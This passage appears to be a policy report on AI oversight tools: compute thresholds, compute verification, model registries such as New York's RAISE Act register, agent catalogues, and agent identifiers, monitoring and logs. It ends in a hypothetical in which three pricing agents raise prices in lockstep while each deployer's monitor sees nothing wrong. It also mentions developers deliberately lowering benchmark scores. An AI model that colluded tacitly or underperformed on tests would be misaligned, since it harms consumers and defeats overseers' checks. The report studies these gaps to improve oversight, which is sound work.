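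New York's test was more complicated at first. According to A&O Shearman, the December 2025 version counted a model as a frontier model only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and its computing costs exceeded $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing costs exceeded $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul complained about the bill's lack of specificity when she signed it, and that on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law.

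Davis Polk notes that New York's amended compute threshold is identical to California's. California's definition has no clause on distillation, so New York seems to have dropped the only provision in these laws that dealt directly with distillation. Apart from a duty to register, New York will mostly require publication, as California does.

### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend the use of training compute in regulation mainly on practical grounds. A regulator can learn the figure before training ends, and often before it starts, but can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. The figure is also easy to calculate. Developers can't easily cheat by using less compute, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model. They might, however, deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful.

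Few companies have to report because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the processors costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵-operation run and about $70 million for a 10²⁶-operation run, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most university groups and small companies spend less than this, so they don't have to report.

Compute is only a rough indicator of risk, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it measures danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its average prediction error. Lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Some abilities appear to improve suddenly as loss falls smoothly, and a few get worse. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

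They conclude that a threshold should determine which models get a closer look, and that later tests should mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already treats large online platforms this way. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, whether or not anyone has shown that they cause harm.

Computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects even this modest use of a fixed number in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are meant to do. Both sides agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they dispute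 whether a crude filter stays useful long enough to be worth writing into law.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold every year. A capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations then takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after t years:

| Years later | Compute needed | Above the 10²⁶ line? | Above the 10²⁵ line? |
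|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

At this rate, the compute requirement would fall tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty-five months. If the requirement only halved each year, the same fall would take three years and four months, which would give regulators more time but not change the result.

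Cheaper processors add to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the machine-learning computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Under this estimate and the threefold assumption, the cost of a $70 million capability would fall to just under $1 million in three years. Almost any company could then afford such a model, which only a few can now. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours regulating through compute, also expects progress in hardware and software to erode many of these mechanisms.

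Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch models with a particular ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, it has to fall as training gets more efficient. If regators want to watch the most advanced models, whatever those can do, it has to rise because the largest training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year.

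European law leans towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. On that reading, the law no longer targets a three-year-old capability in a cheap new model, even though it is as dangerous as before. California's legislature acknowledges a similar gap in SB 53, where it finds that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and could need further legislation.

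A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising. A regulator that keeps the same threshold could therefore receive more and more notices while the capability that originally worried it appears in models below the threshold.

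The EU can revise its threshold more easily than California can. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold itself through a delegated act, while California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim and Koessler claim both among the advantages of using compute, so the department may find compute hard to replace.

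A company can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation each time it answers, for instance by having it reason at length or produce many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as models above it. The gains tend to level off, though, and someone given 100,000 times the usual computation might not be able to use most of it. Revising the threshold cannot fix this weakness, because a threshold that included this computation would depend on how each customer uses the model, which no developer can report before training.

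Post-training raises a similar problem. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute and many companies fine-tune the same model. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times. The European, Californian and New York rules count the developer's own fine-tuning. That seems safer, at least if developers move more of their spending to the later stages, but it still measures operations rather than the gain in ability.

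### Triggers based on revenue and measured ability

New York and California already combine compute with company size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the $500 million revenue test replaced New York's earlier definition of a large developer, which was based on computing costs. An outsider can check revenue against audited accounts, and the test doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But revenue doesn't measure danger. A new company with rich investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and still be exempt from the duties that apply only to large developers.

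The United States has since turned to measuring what models can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government to assess a model during development, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

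This trigger is much more closely tied to the risk than a count of operations is. It could cover a small, efficient model that is very good at breaking into networks and exclude a huge one that isn't. Secrecy may also ease Critch and Krueger's worry about groups that stay just under a limit, since the groups wouldn't know exactly where it is.

Participation under the order is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a licensing requirement. It also requires no routine report that would reveal a model whose developer doesn't come forward. The public can't see the test or the capability threshold. Heim and Koessler expected roughly this trade-off, and argued that capability tests come too late and cost too much to serve as the initial filter. A compute notice could tell the government that a model is coming, and a capability test could follow, which would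 use each for what it does well. American federal policy had a mandatory notice until January 2025 and acquired a capability threshold in 2026, but has not had both at once.

### Checking what a developer reports

A compute report is only as reliable as the developer's own figures unless someone else holds evidence to check them against. When the developer rents its machines, the cloud company holds that evidence. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers whose use of compute passed a threshold, which the government would adjust over time.

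A cloud company can calculate an upper limit on a training run's compute without seeing the model, because it knows the number of processors, the hours and the peak speed. The only other term in the hardware formula is utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. In the worked example, 10,000 H100s running for 105 days could have performed at most 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A reported total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ implies 40% utilisation, which is plausible. If the same developer reported 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, that would imply only 10% utilisation, and a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

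Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign person who used their machines for a training run above 10²⁶ operations on a large cluster. The rules would also have required foreign resellers to verify their customers and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account. This part of the order did not cover American customers.

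Customer checks can miss large training runs. A developer can split a run between several providers so that each sees only a share too small to raise concern. Someone therefore has to combine the providers' records. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it, and the largest developers are the most likely to own theirs. The order's separate duty to report clusters would have helped with these companies, but it covered only machines in a single data centre. Billing records also don't show whether processors were training a new model or running an existing one.

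Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google's DeepMind, addresses the harder problem of verifying that large training runs obey agreed rules. Among the earlier work it cites is "proof-of-learning", a technique that shows how such a check could go:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, with a record of the data used between them.
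2. An inspector picks a few intervals, preferably ones the developer couldn't predict.
3. The inspector repeats the training from the start of each interval and checks that the result matches the next saved copy closely enough.

Exact matches are unlikely because processors round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector needs a tolerance loose enough to accept genuine runs but tight enough to reject forgeries. Repeating 1% of the example run would take 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or about a day on the original 10,000 processors. The inspector would also need the weights and the training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and reveal far more than a cloud company's billing records.

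Repeating part of a declared run can show that it took place as described, but not that it was the only run. To rule out others, an inspector has to know where the large stocks of processors are and what each was doing, which again calls for cluster reports and the purchase records that Critch and Krueger suggested monitoring in 2020.

### What a training report leaves out

Even an accurate report describes only how a developer made a model, not how many copies are running. A company that ran ten agents would file the same notice as one that ran tens of thousands. The example model needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹, to produce one token. If the machines that trained it then ran it at the same 40% utilisation, they could produce almost 5 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 100,000 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Real systems would probably support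 fewer, since generating text tends to use processors less efficiently than training does.

The reports also leave out the tools a model can use. A model with a mailbox, a code repository and a payment card can do far more than the same model limited to answering questions. The Commission recommends that a provider describe its model's expected tool use only when the provider is contesting the systemic-risk label. California's public report has to cover intended uses, which may hint at the tools, but it reflects the developer's expectations at release, before customers connect tools of their own.

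These reports do not cover interaction between systems. Two notices filed in Brussels would show that two models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but not that agents built on them are bidding against each other or passing code back and forth. Group B in Critch and Krueger's example, which only published an algorithm, might have no compute to report. Many deployers may also have nothing to report, because none of these rules require a compute report from a company that rents a model and runs thousands of agents on it without retraining it.

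## Registers of developers and models, and catalogues of agents

A registry, or register, is a maintained list of developers, models or agents that records the same facts about each. A legislature can require anyone to file an entry, including companies that don't have to report compute because they only rent a model. Official registers so far cover developers, large models or systems with particular uses. Researchers have compiled lists of agents, but they can't force companies to answer their questions.

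### Proposals for a national registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that governments should begin by finding out who is training the most powerful models. They pointed out that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that each company could only guess what its rivals were building. Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and advised OpenAI on policy, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company.

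Under their plan, each country would register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first, possibly under existing export-control law. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but they would keep the model and data files themselves. Only governments would see the descriptions, and they would have to protect trade secrets.

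The plan would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to help with enforcement. A bank renting a model, for example, would ask the developer for proof of registration to avoid breaking the law. If most paying customers refused to use unregistered models, the government would not have to find every one itself. Hadfield and colleagues wanted substantial penalties for inadequate or deceptive descriptions, including removal from the registry.

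They present registration as lighter than licensing because it would not necessarily impose any other requirement. But because unregistered models would be banned, removing a model from the registry would take it off the market, much as withdrawing a licence does. An official could remove a model because its developer had described it dishonestly but, unlike a licensing regulator, could not remove one because an honest description showed it to be dangerous.

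*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the 2023 plan in more detail. Hadfield was one of its authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it isn't independent support for the plan. It proposes setting the registration threshold just above the models already on the market, so that nobody would have to register retrospectively, and requiring developers to register a new model before releasing it to the public.

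An entry would name the developer and state whether the model is open source. It would give the number of parameters, the compute used in training and afterwards, the amount, type and origin of the training data, and a general description of the architecture and hardware. The developer would also describe the model's functions, its security measures, the results of any tests it had run, and the techniques it uses to monitor the model after release. Only the monitoring field is specifically about the period after release, and it would not include what the developer had found.

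McKernon and colleagues rely heavily on precedents from other industries. When a company incorporates, it names someone to accept legal papers on its behalf, which makes it possible to sue the company. Chemical suppliers in the European Union register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins have to report who has access to these materials and how the laboratory keeps them secure. Inspectors then confirm the information, and key staff undergo background checks.

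The laboratory register is stricter than the proposed AI registry would be. McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring customers to use only registered models, and secondarily by fining developers a percentage of annual turnover. Customers can easily check that a model is registered, but not whether its stated training data or test results are accurate, so someone with access to the developer's records would still have to check those.

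### Registers based on use

Some governments already had registers by 2024, but these served narrower purposes. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant one to New York City, where the mayor ordered agencies in 2019 to list the algorithmic tools that helped them make decisions that materially affected the public. Each entry gave the agency, the tool's name, its purpose and overall function, and the date the agency began using it. A later city plan added details such as the type of model and its training data. The register recorded actual uses, which the national proposals largely leave out, but it covered only the city's own tools.

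China announced a national algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. Developers must file algorithms that generate new content or have what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". McKernon and colleagues reported in 2024 that a filing contains basic facts, such as the provider's name and the algorithm's field of application, and the provider's own assessment of the algorithm. The provider has ten days from publication to file, so an algorithm may already be in use when officials learn of it.

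A filing duty based on what an algorithm does can apply to small companies. A start-up that offers a text generator may have to file in China even if it used a thousandth of the compute that would bring it under the Californian or New York laws. However, McKernon and colleagues found that none of the official schemes they surveyed, including China's, gave governments adequate insight into models' abilities, architecture, compute or security. They say the Chinese registry is mainly meant to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. It may do that well, so Critch's caution about illegitimate demands for accountability applies here.

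The European Union's database covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as AI for critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and migration. McKernon and colleagues regard the database mainly as a contact directory, because other parts of the act require high-risk systems to have risk assessments, activity logs and strong security. Officials can still use it to find whom to call when something goes wrong. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had moved the act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, outsiders probably can't rule out that a system missing from the database is high-risk.

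### New York's register of developers

New York State has since created its own register under the RAISE Act. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers, those above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. Companies based elsewhere can also be covered, because the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York.

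The legal text, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give:

- the developer's name and any other names it does business under;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
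- three contacts, who are responsible for answering government inquiries.

None of these items describes a model. The state office that runs the register may ask for more, but the law doesn't require the statement to name the company's models or give their size, training data or abilities. An outsider would have to look for those details in the reports developers publish when they release a model.

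The ownership rules require more disclosure from private developers than from public ones. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only those who own at least half. If no shareholder owns that much, it doesn't have to name anyone, even though a few large investors may have considerable influence over it.

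Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a reported fact changes materially or the model gets a new owner. They share the cost of running the scheme. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list omits the details of their contacts, which government officials can see.

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that DIGIT had just made its first full-time appointment and expected to hire more staff in the following weeks and months. Department staff experienced in technology, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the scheme. Finding errors in several companies' safety frameworks and risk summaries takes much more work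 than checking names and addresses. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks.

A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. Over a year, that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A fine of even 1% of turnover, along the lines McKernon and colleagues propose, would be $5 million. The state's attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Those larger penalties apply to failures such as misleading statements, missing safety documents, or breaches of the developer's own safety framework.

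The state may have other ways to act against a company that doesn't register, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to give details. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, a week after the portal opened. Members of the public can't sue under the act, but they can send DIGIT reports of suspected safety incidents, and DIGIT must publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives.

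### Secrets, burden and stale entries

AI companies have good reasons to dislike registries, since an entry could reveal a model's design or the source of its training data to competitors. McKernon and colleagues take this seriously and also warn of safety risks, because details of training methods could help people build a powerful model without knowing how to do so safely, and sharing data could encourage races between developers. They propose collecting only what the registry needs for its purposes, storing it securely and keeping it confidential where practical. New York avoids much of the problem by collecting almost no technical information.

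Hadfield and colleagues say that it isn't democratically legitimate for only AI companies to know what their models can do, but their confidential registry would share that knowledge mainly with officials. They preferred this to the draft EU AI Act of the time, which would have put model details in a public database. But if rival companies or independent researchers could see an entry, they might notice a false statement that an overworked official would miss. One compromise would be to publish the basic facts and restrict the rest, and Hadfield and colleagues leave room for sharing some information with the public.

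Filing also takes time, especially if each country asks for different information. McKernon and colleagues would ask mostly for information developers already have, and would like countries to recognise one another's registrations. They would also let developers group related models into a family and keep full information up to date only for the most capable model on each important measure.

This last concession reduces paperwork but loses information about which models matter in practice. Suppose a developer sells a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one, and the large one does better on every measure. Only the large model's entry would then have to stay up to date. But most customers might run their agents on the cheap one, especially if they need thousands at once.

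Entries also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct each entry twice a year, so a change made just after one review could stay off the register for almost six months. New York handles this better by requiring renewal when there is a material change, although the information covered seldom changes. The quarterly risk summaries that large developers must file with DIGIT contain more information, but they are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so a risk identified on 2 January may not reach the state until 30 April. Incident reports are normally due within 72 hours, but developers file them only when an incident has occurred.

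A customer might also mistake registration for approval. Hadfield and colleagues probably encourage this a little by describing registration as a way to separate scrupulous developers, the "good guys", from those who deserve closer scrutiny. They admit that most or all of the developers who comply will mean no harm. A customer could learn from an entry that the developer was willing to fill in a form, and might usefully treat a missing entry as a warning, but could not tell from either whether the model was safe.

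Some developers worry more about what might follow a registry than about the registry itself. McKernon and colleagues say it isn't meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and they leave licensing and mandatory safety standards out of their plan because AI safety testing is still immature. But they also list licensing, limits on access to the most powerful models, and compulsory off switches among the measures a registry could later support. A developer could reasonably oppose a registry because it opposes those measures, and others could just as reasonably want one because they think some of the measures will be necessary.

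### Catalogues of agents

None of these official registers is designed to list AI agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents a public database of agents already in use, intended to fill that gap. For each agent that met the criteria, the database records its components, including the underlying model and the tools it could use. It also records the agent's fields of application, such as software engineering or operating a computer, and what the developer did to manage risk, such as running tests or adding safeguards.

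The people who catalogued the agents relied on public information and correspondence with the developers. Developers generally said plenty about their agents' abilities and intended uses, but little about safety and risk management. This is unsurprising, since describing an agent's abilities helps to sell it. A company that published no safety results may still have run tests, but customers and other outsiders can't judge them.

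*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) studies a narrower sample in more depth. It covers 30 widely used products that can act with a high degree of independence, chosen because the most widely deployed agents probably have the greatest effect on the systems around them. The researchers coded six categories of information: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. The interaction category is especially relevant where many agents share websites and services, because an agent's effects there depend partly on how it deals with other systems.

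Percentages from the two editions are not comparable because the researchers chose the agents differently. If safety tests had been published for a larger share of agents in the later edition, for example, the reason might be that large companies with widely used products publish more, even if no developer had changed its practice. Comparing only the agents that appear in both editions would be better, though their developers may have changed them almost completely in between.

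The table compares the two registry proposals and New York's register with the researchers' catalogues.

| List | What an entry contains | Who supplies it | Who can read it | What happens if it is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues' proposed registry | Size, training methods, training data and known abilities of a model | Developers of large models | Government, with some information possibly shared publicly | Penalties, including removal; nobody may use an unregistered model |
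| McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry | Technical details, security, tests and monitoring methods for a model | Developers of frontier models | Government; confidential where practical | Fines based on turnover; customers must check for registration |
| New York's register | Names, addresses, major owners and contacts of a company | Large frontier developers | DIGIT; the public gets a list of companies | $1,000 a day, and possibly other action by the state |
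| AI Agent Index, both editions | An agent's components or capabilities, and information on testing and safety | Researchers, from public sources and, in the first edition at least, letters to developers | Everyone | No legal penalty; a gap becomes part of the findings |

Researchers who catalogue agents can look for the same information about each one and show where it is missing, without waiting for a legislature to agree on a definition of an agent. But they depend on companies' willingness to talk, and a company has less reason to reply if it has more to hide.

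Concentrating on popular products makes sense for a small research team, but it leaves out agents that companies build for their own use, which could have access to sensitive records or powerful software. It also leaves out newly released agents until enough people use them. Popularity is therefore a poor filter for an overseer looking for unusual risks, although it's a good one for finding products whose failure would affect many people.

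### What a list cannot show about use

An overseer with a complete list of agents would still not know what customers do with them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments also need information about how businesses build models into their products, how people use those products, and what effects follow. They want governments to connect this information, because a count of incidents is hard to interpret without data on how much people used the system involved.

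Their example of recruitment software shows why. Suppose hundreds of employers screen job applications with programs from different vendors, and most of those programs run on the same two or three models. If one model treats certain names unfairly, the same applicants may be rejected by many companies. Each employer sees only its own rejections, and a register entry for the model would not show that recruiters depend on it. An overseer could discover the dependence only by combining records from several companies.

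The necessary information is spread along the supply chain. A model host, the company whose servers run the model, can count requests and often knows which businesses send them. The company that builds the application knows more about what its users are trying to do. OpenAI has both roles with ChatGPT. But when Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4, Duolingo received its users' data, and OpenAI also received and processed it as the host.

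Stein and colleagues suggest data that governments could begin to request, and they give the drawbacks of each.

| Information | Usual source | What a government could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use of a model | Model host | Which systems are spreading fastest | The figure is crude |
| Use by industry | Model host | Whether a critical sector depends heavily on one supplier | It may reveal commercial opportunities to competitors |
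| Purpose of requests | Application developer | Which uses need a regulator's attention first | It may also be commercially sensitive |
| Extent of tool use | Application developer | How far systems could operate without people | The tools may be proprietary |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | No single source | How much misuse occurs and whether safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

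The drawback in the last row may be the most serious. If the press or a regulator treats a high number of closed accounts as evidence of a dangerous product, the company that searches hardest for misuse will look worst, and it could improve its figures by searching less. A government would therefore have to ask how each company detects misuse before comparing totals.

Companies could supply some of this voluntarily. Stein and colleagues note that in 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, which governments could extend to data on later use. But some companies will share more than others, so a regulator may know most about the most cooperative ones. A legal duty to share data would reduce this problem. Britain's Office for National Statistics can require businesses to answer surveys, and receives combined payment data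 from payment companies without needing to see each customer's purchases.

Such monitoring has had mixed results outside AI. American drug regulators connect doctors' reports about individual patients with population-wide evidence, which helps them add warnings to a drug or withdraw it. Investigations of transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor. Their case for AI monitoring relies mostly on comparisons like these, so it gives stronger support for the need for data than for the claim that governments would use the data well.

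Models that anyone can download create a further gap. When a company runs such a model on rented cloud machines, there is still a host that receives and processes the data, but if thousands of people run copies on their own computers, each of them is a host and nobody can count them all.

### Following one agent through the registers

A hypothetical freight company in Buffalo has 80 employees and annual revenue of $30 million. It rents a model from a large AI developer and uses it to build an agent that books lorries. The company gives the agent a mailbox, access to the warehouse database and an account from which it can pay hauliers up to $5,000 at a time. The company doesn't train or alter the model.

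The AI developer must register in New York if it meets the state's tests. The freight company does not have to, because buying or using someone else's model doesn't by itself make a business a frontier developer, as the National Law Review explains. If the freight company fine-tuned the model, its status would need closer legal review, but only companies with revenue above $500 million would have to register. DIGIT would therefore know the AI developer's owners and address but nothing about the agent in Buffalo.

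The registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would list the underlying model, and the freight company would have to confirm that listing before using the model. Their plan doesn't include recording these checks. Doing so would give the registry a rough list of the businesses that use each model, but the list would still omit the mailbox and the payment account. McKernon and colleagues want a more detailed entry that includes the model's functions and test results, but the AI developer would prepare it without knowing what the freight company would connect to the model.

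Europe's database probably wouldn't include the agent either, even if the company offered it there, because booking lorries isn't one of the uses listed above. A version that decided which students a college should admit would probably count as high-risk, and its provider would have to register once the postponed duties apply. If the company offered the agent in China, the rules there might come closer to covering it, because they can apply to algorithms of any size that generate new content. A filing would give the company's name and the field of freight transport, but not necessarily the agent's $5,000 spending limit.

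The agent would not appear in the AI Agent Index because it is a private tool, not a widely used product. If the freight company sold it to thousands of other hauliers, the index's researchers might eventually add it. Their entry could describe the product's usual tools and safeguards, but a customer might since have raised the spending limit or connected a second bank account.

Now suppose the agent pays the same haulier 40 times in one night, for a total of $200,000. The haulier's own agent confirms each booking as it arrives. New York's register would help an investigator contact the AI developer, and the developer could probably find the freight company's account. The details of the 40 payments would be in the records of the two companies, the mail provider and the bank, if they had kept them and could tell which messages came from an agent.

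## Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs for AI agents

In the Buffalo example, the bank sees 40 payments leave one account overnight but may not know that an AI agent made them. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues look for ways to fill such gaps in visibility, which they define as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assess identifiers that mark what an agent does, real-time monitoring of its actions, and activity logs that investigators can read afterwards. They present these as options and call for more research into whether the measures are feasible and how to limit the harm they could do, rather than for immediate adoption.

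Most of the paper concerns agents that a deployer runs for its users. The deployer already sees such an agent's steps, so it needs no new access to attach identifiers, run checks or keep logs. The measures could also cover agents that an organisation uses only internally, which may matter most for organisations that many others depend on, such as banks and cloud companies.

### Identifiers and agent cards

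The designer of an identifier has to decide which of an agent's outputs should carry it. A request to a payment service can carry the identifier in its header, the block of technical information at its start, but a picture needs a watermark, which a determined user may be able to remove. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing outputs with significant effects, such as purchases or requests for computing power above a certain amount.

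The designer also has to decide who can see the identifier. For a bank transfer, the viewers could be the bank, the recipient, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination. Other agents may need to see it too, because some risks only arise when agents interact.

Some identifiers are more specific than others. An identifier that shows only that an agent was involved is enough to warn people that they aren't dealing with a human, or to count how often agents act in a high-risk field. Tracing an incident requires a unique identifier for each running agent, with cryptographic protection against forgery.

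An agent card is further information linked to the identifier. The table shows what it could contain, with the Buffalo agent as an example.

| Subject | Possible contents | The Buffalo agent's card |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying system | Test results, earlier incidents, components | The rented model and its developer's test results |
| This particular agent | Goal, tools, permissions, lifespan, who or what started it, how easily people can oversee it | Books lorries; has a mailbox, the warehouse database and payments of up to $5,000 |
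| People and companies involved | User, developers, compute provider, tool providers | The freight company, the AI developer, the mail provider and the bank |

The middle row contains the facts that the official registers leave out. Chan and colleagues would let a card record both the goal the user set and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. The apparent goal would be very useful, but someone would have to judge what it is and keep updating that judgment. A fuller card also takes more work to compile and reveals more about the user, so they suggest asking for more detail as the risk of the activity rises.

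They give a financial scam as an example of how this could work:

1. Members of the public report to a regulator that an agent is running a scam.
2. The regulator finds the agent's identifier in the records of its transactions.
3. It looks up the matching agent card and finds the deployer.
4. It asks the deployer to investigate further or shut the agent down.

Tracing a payment through the agent's identifier would take the regulator past the account name, where an investigation might otherwise stop. This works only if the bank stored the identifier with the payment, the identifier is unique to that agent, and the deployer responds to the regulator. A mark showing only that an agent made the payment could leave thousands of candidates. Shutting the agent down doesn't return anyone's money, and the person behind it could start another the same day unless the agent's card or the deployer's records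 also identified that person.

### Monitoring without a log

Real-time monitoring has to be largely automatic because there are too many agents, acting too quickly, for people to follow. It works best for clear rules, such as a cap on usage or a ban on certain activities, certain tools or sending out sensitive data. In Buffalo, a cap of $20,000 a night would have stopped the fifth payment of $5,000. The deployer could then have held further payments until the freight company approved them, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could request human review of any such interruption.

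None of this requires a stored log. A messaging app can delete a harmful message as it arrives without keeping a copy, and a deployer can check an agent's actions in the same way. Enforcing the cap in Buffalo requires only a running total, not a record of what each payment was for. Business customers care about whether logs are stored because their agents may handle confidential documents. By 2024, some cloud companies already offered language models with live abuse checks and no logging, although Google's "no-logging" terms still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours.

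However, a deployer can only flag problems it can recognise at the time. A hiring agent that screens applications, conducts interviews and assesses new staff could be unfair in ways that only become apparent after several years, even if no single decision looked wrong.

Monitoring can also flag an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for instance by running many sub-agents, using large amounts of computing power or controlling many physical systems. A failure by such an agent would do more damage, though its influence isn't harmful in itself.

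Other problems appear only when many agents act together. One agent that moves money rapidly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing the same could overload a bank's servers or crash a market. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to track which agents interact, and flagging when a measure of their collective behaviour passes a threshold. For collusion, that measure could be how closely the agents' prices move together. A deployer can calculate this for its own agents, but if the agents belong to several deployers, someone else would have to combine the data.

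### What to log and how long to keep it

A log can contain only summaries or samples of what an agent did, or it can record every tool use, every change to the agent's memory and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. A regulator might require a complete record for agents in high-risk settings. Investigators would usually prefer more detail, but detailed logs cost more to store, take more expertise to analyse and expose more about the user.

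Deployers and tool providers can each keep logs that the other can't. In the freight example, the deployer's log would show which message led to each payment, and the bank's would show where the money went. Tool providers have their own reason to keep logs, which can help them prevent abuse of their services.

Harm may come to light long after an agent has stopped, so Chan and colleagues think some logs may have to be kept for a significant time afterward, though they don't specify how long. A user can also stop one agent and start another with the same instructions and memory. An investigator would then need both logs and a way to know that the second agent is effectively a continuation of the first. Logs from several agents could also help researchers work out how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another.

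### Three pricing agents and three ordinary logs

Suppose three van-hire firms in the same town each let an AI agent set their daily price, and each agent runs on a different deployer's service. All three firms start at £60 a day. Every Monday, firm A's agent raises its price by £2 if bookings held up the week before. Firm B's agent matches A's price on Tuesday, and firm C's agent matches B's on Wednesday. After ten weeks, all three firms charge £80 a day, a third more than before, although their costs haven't changed.

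Each deployer flags any price change of more than 5% in a day, but no change is that large. The agents never message each other. A's log shows small increases after good weeks, and the logs of B and C show prices keeping up with the local market. A reviewer at any one deployer would probably conclude that its agent was doing its job.

An investigator who put the three logs on one timeline would notice week 6, when C's agent broke down on Wednesday and missed its usual update.

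| Week 6 | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £72 | £70 | £70 |
| Tuesday | £72 | £72 | £70 |
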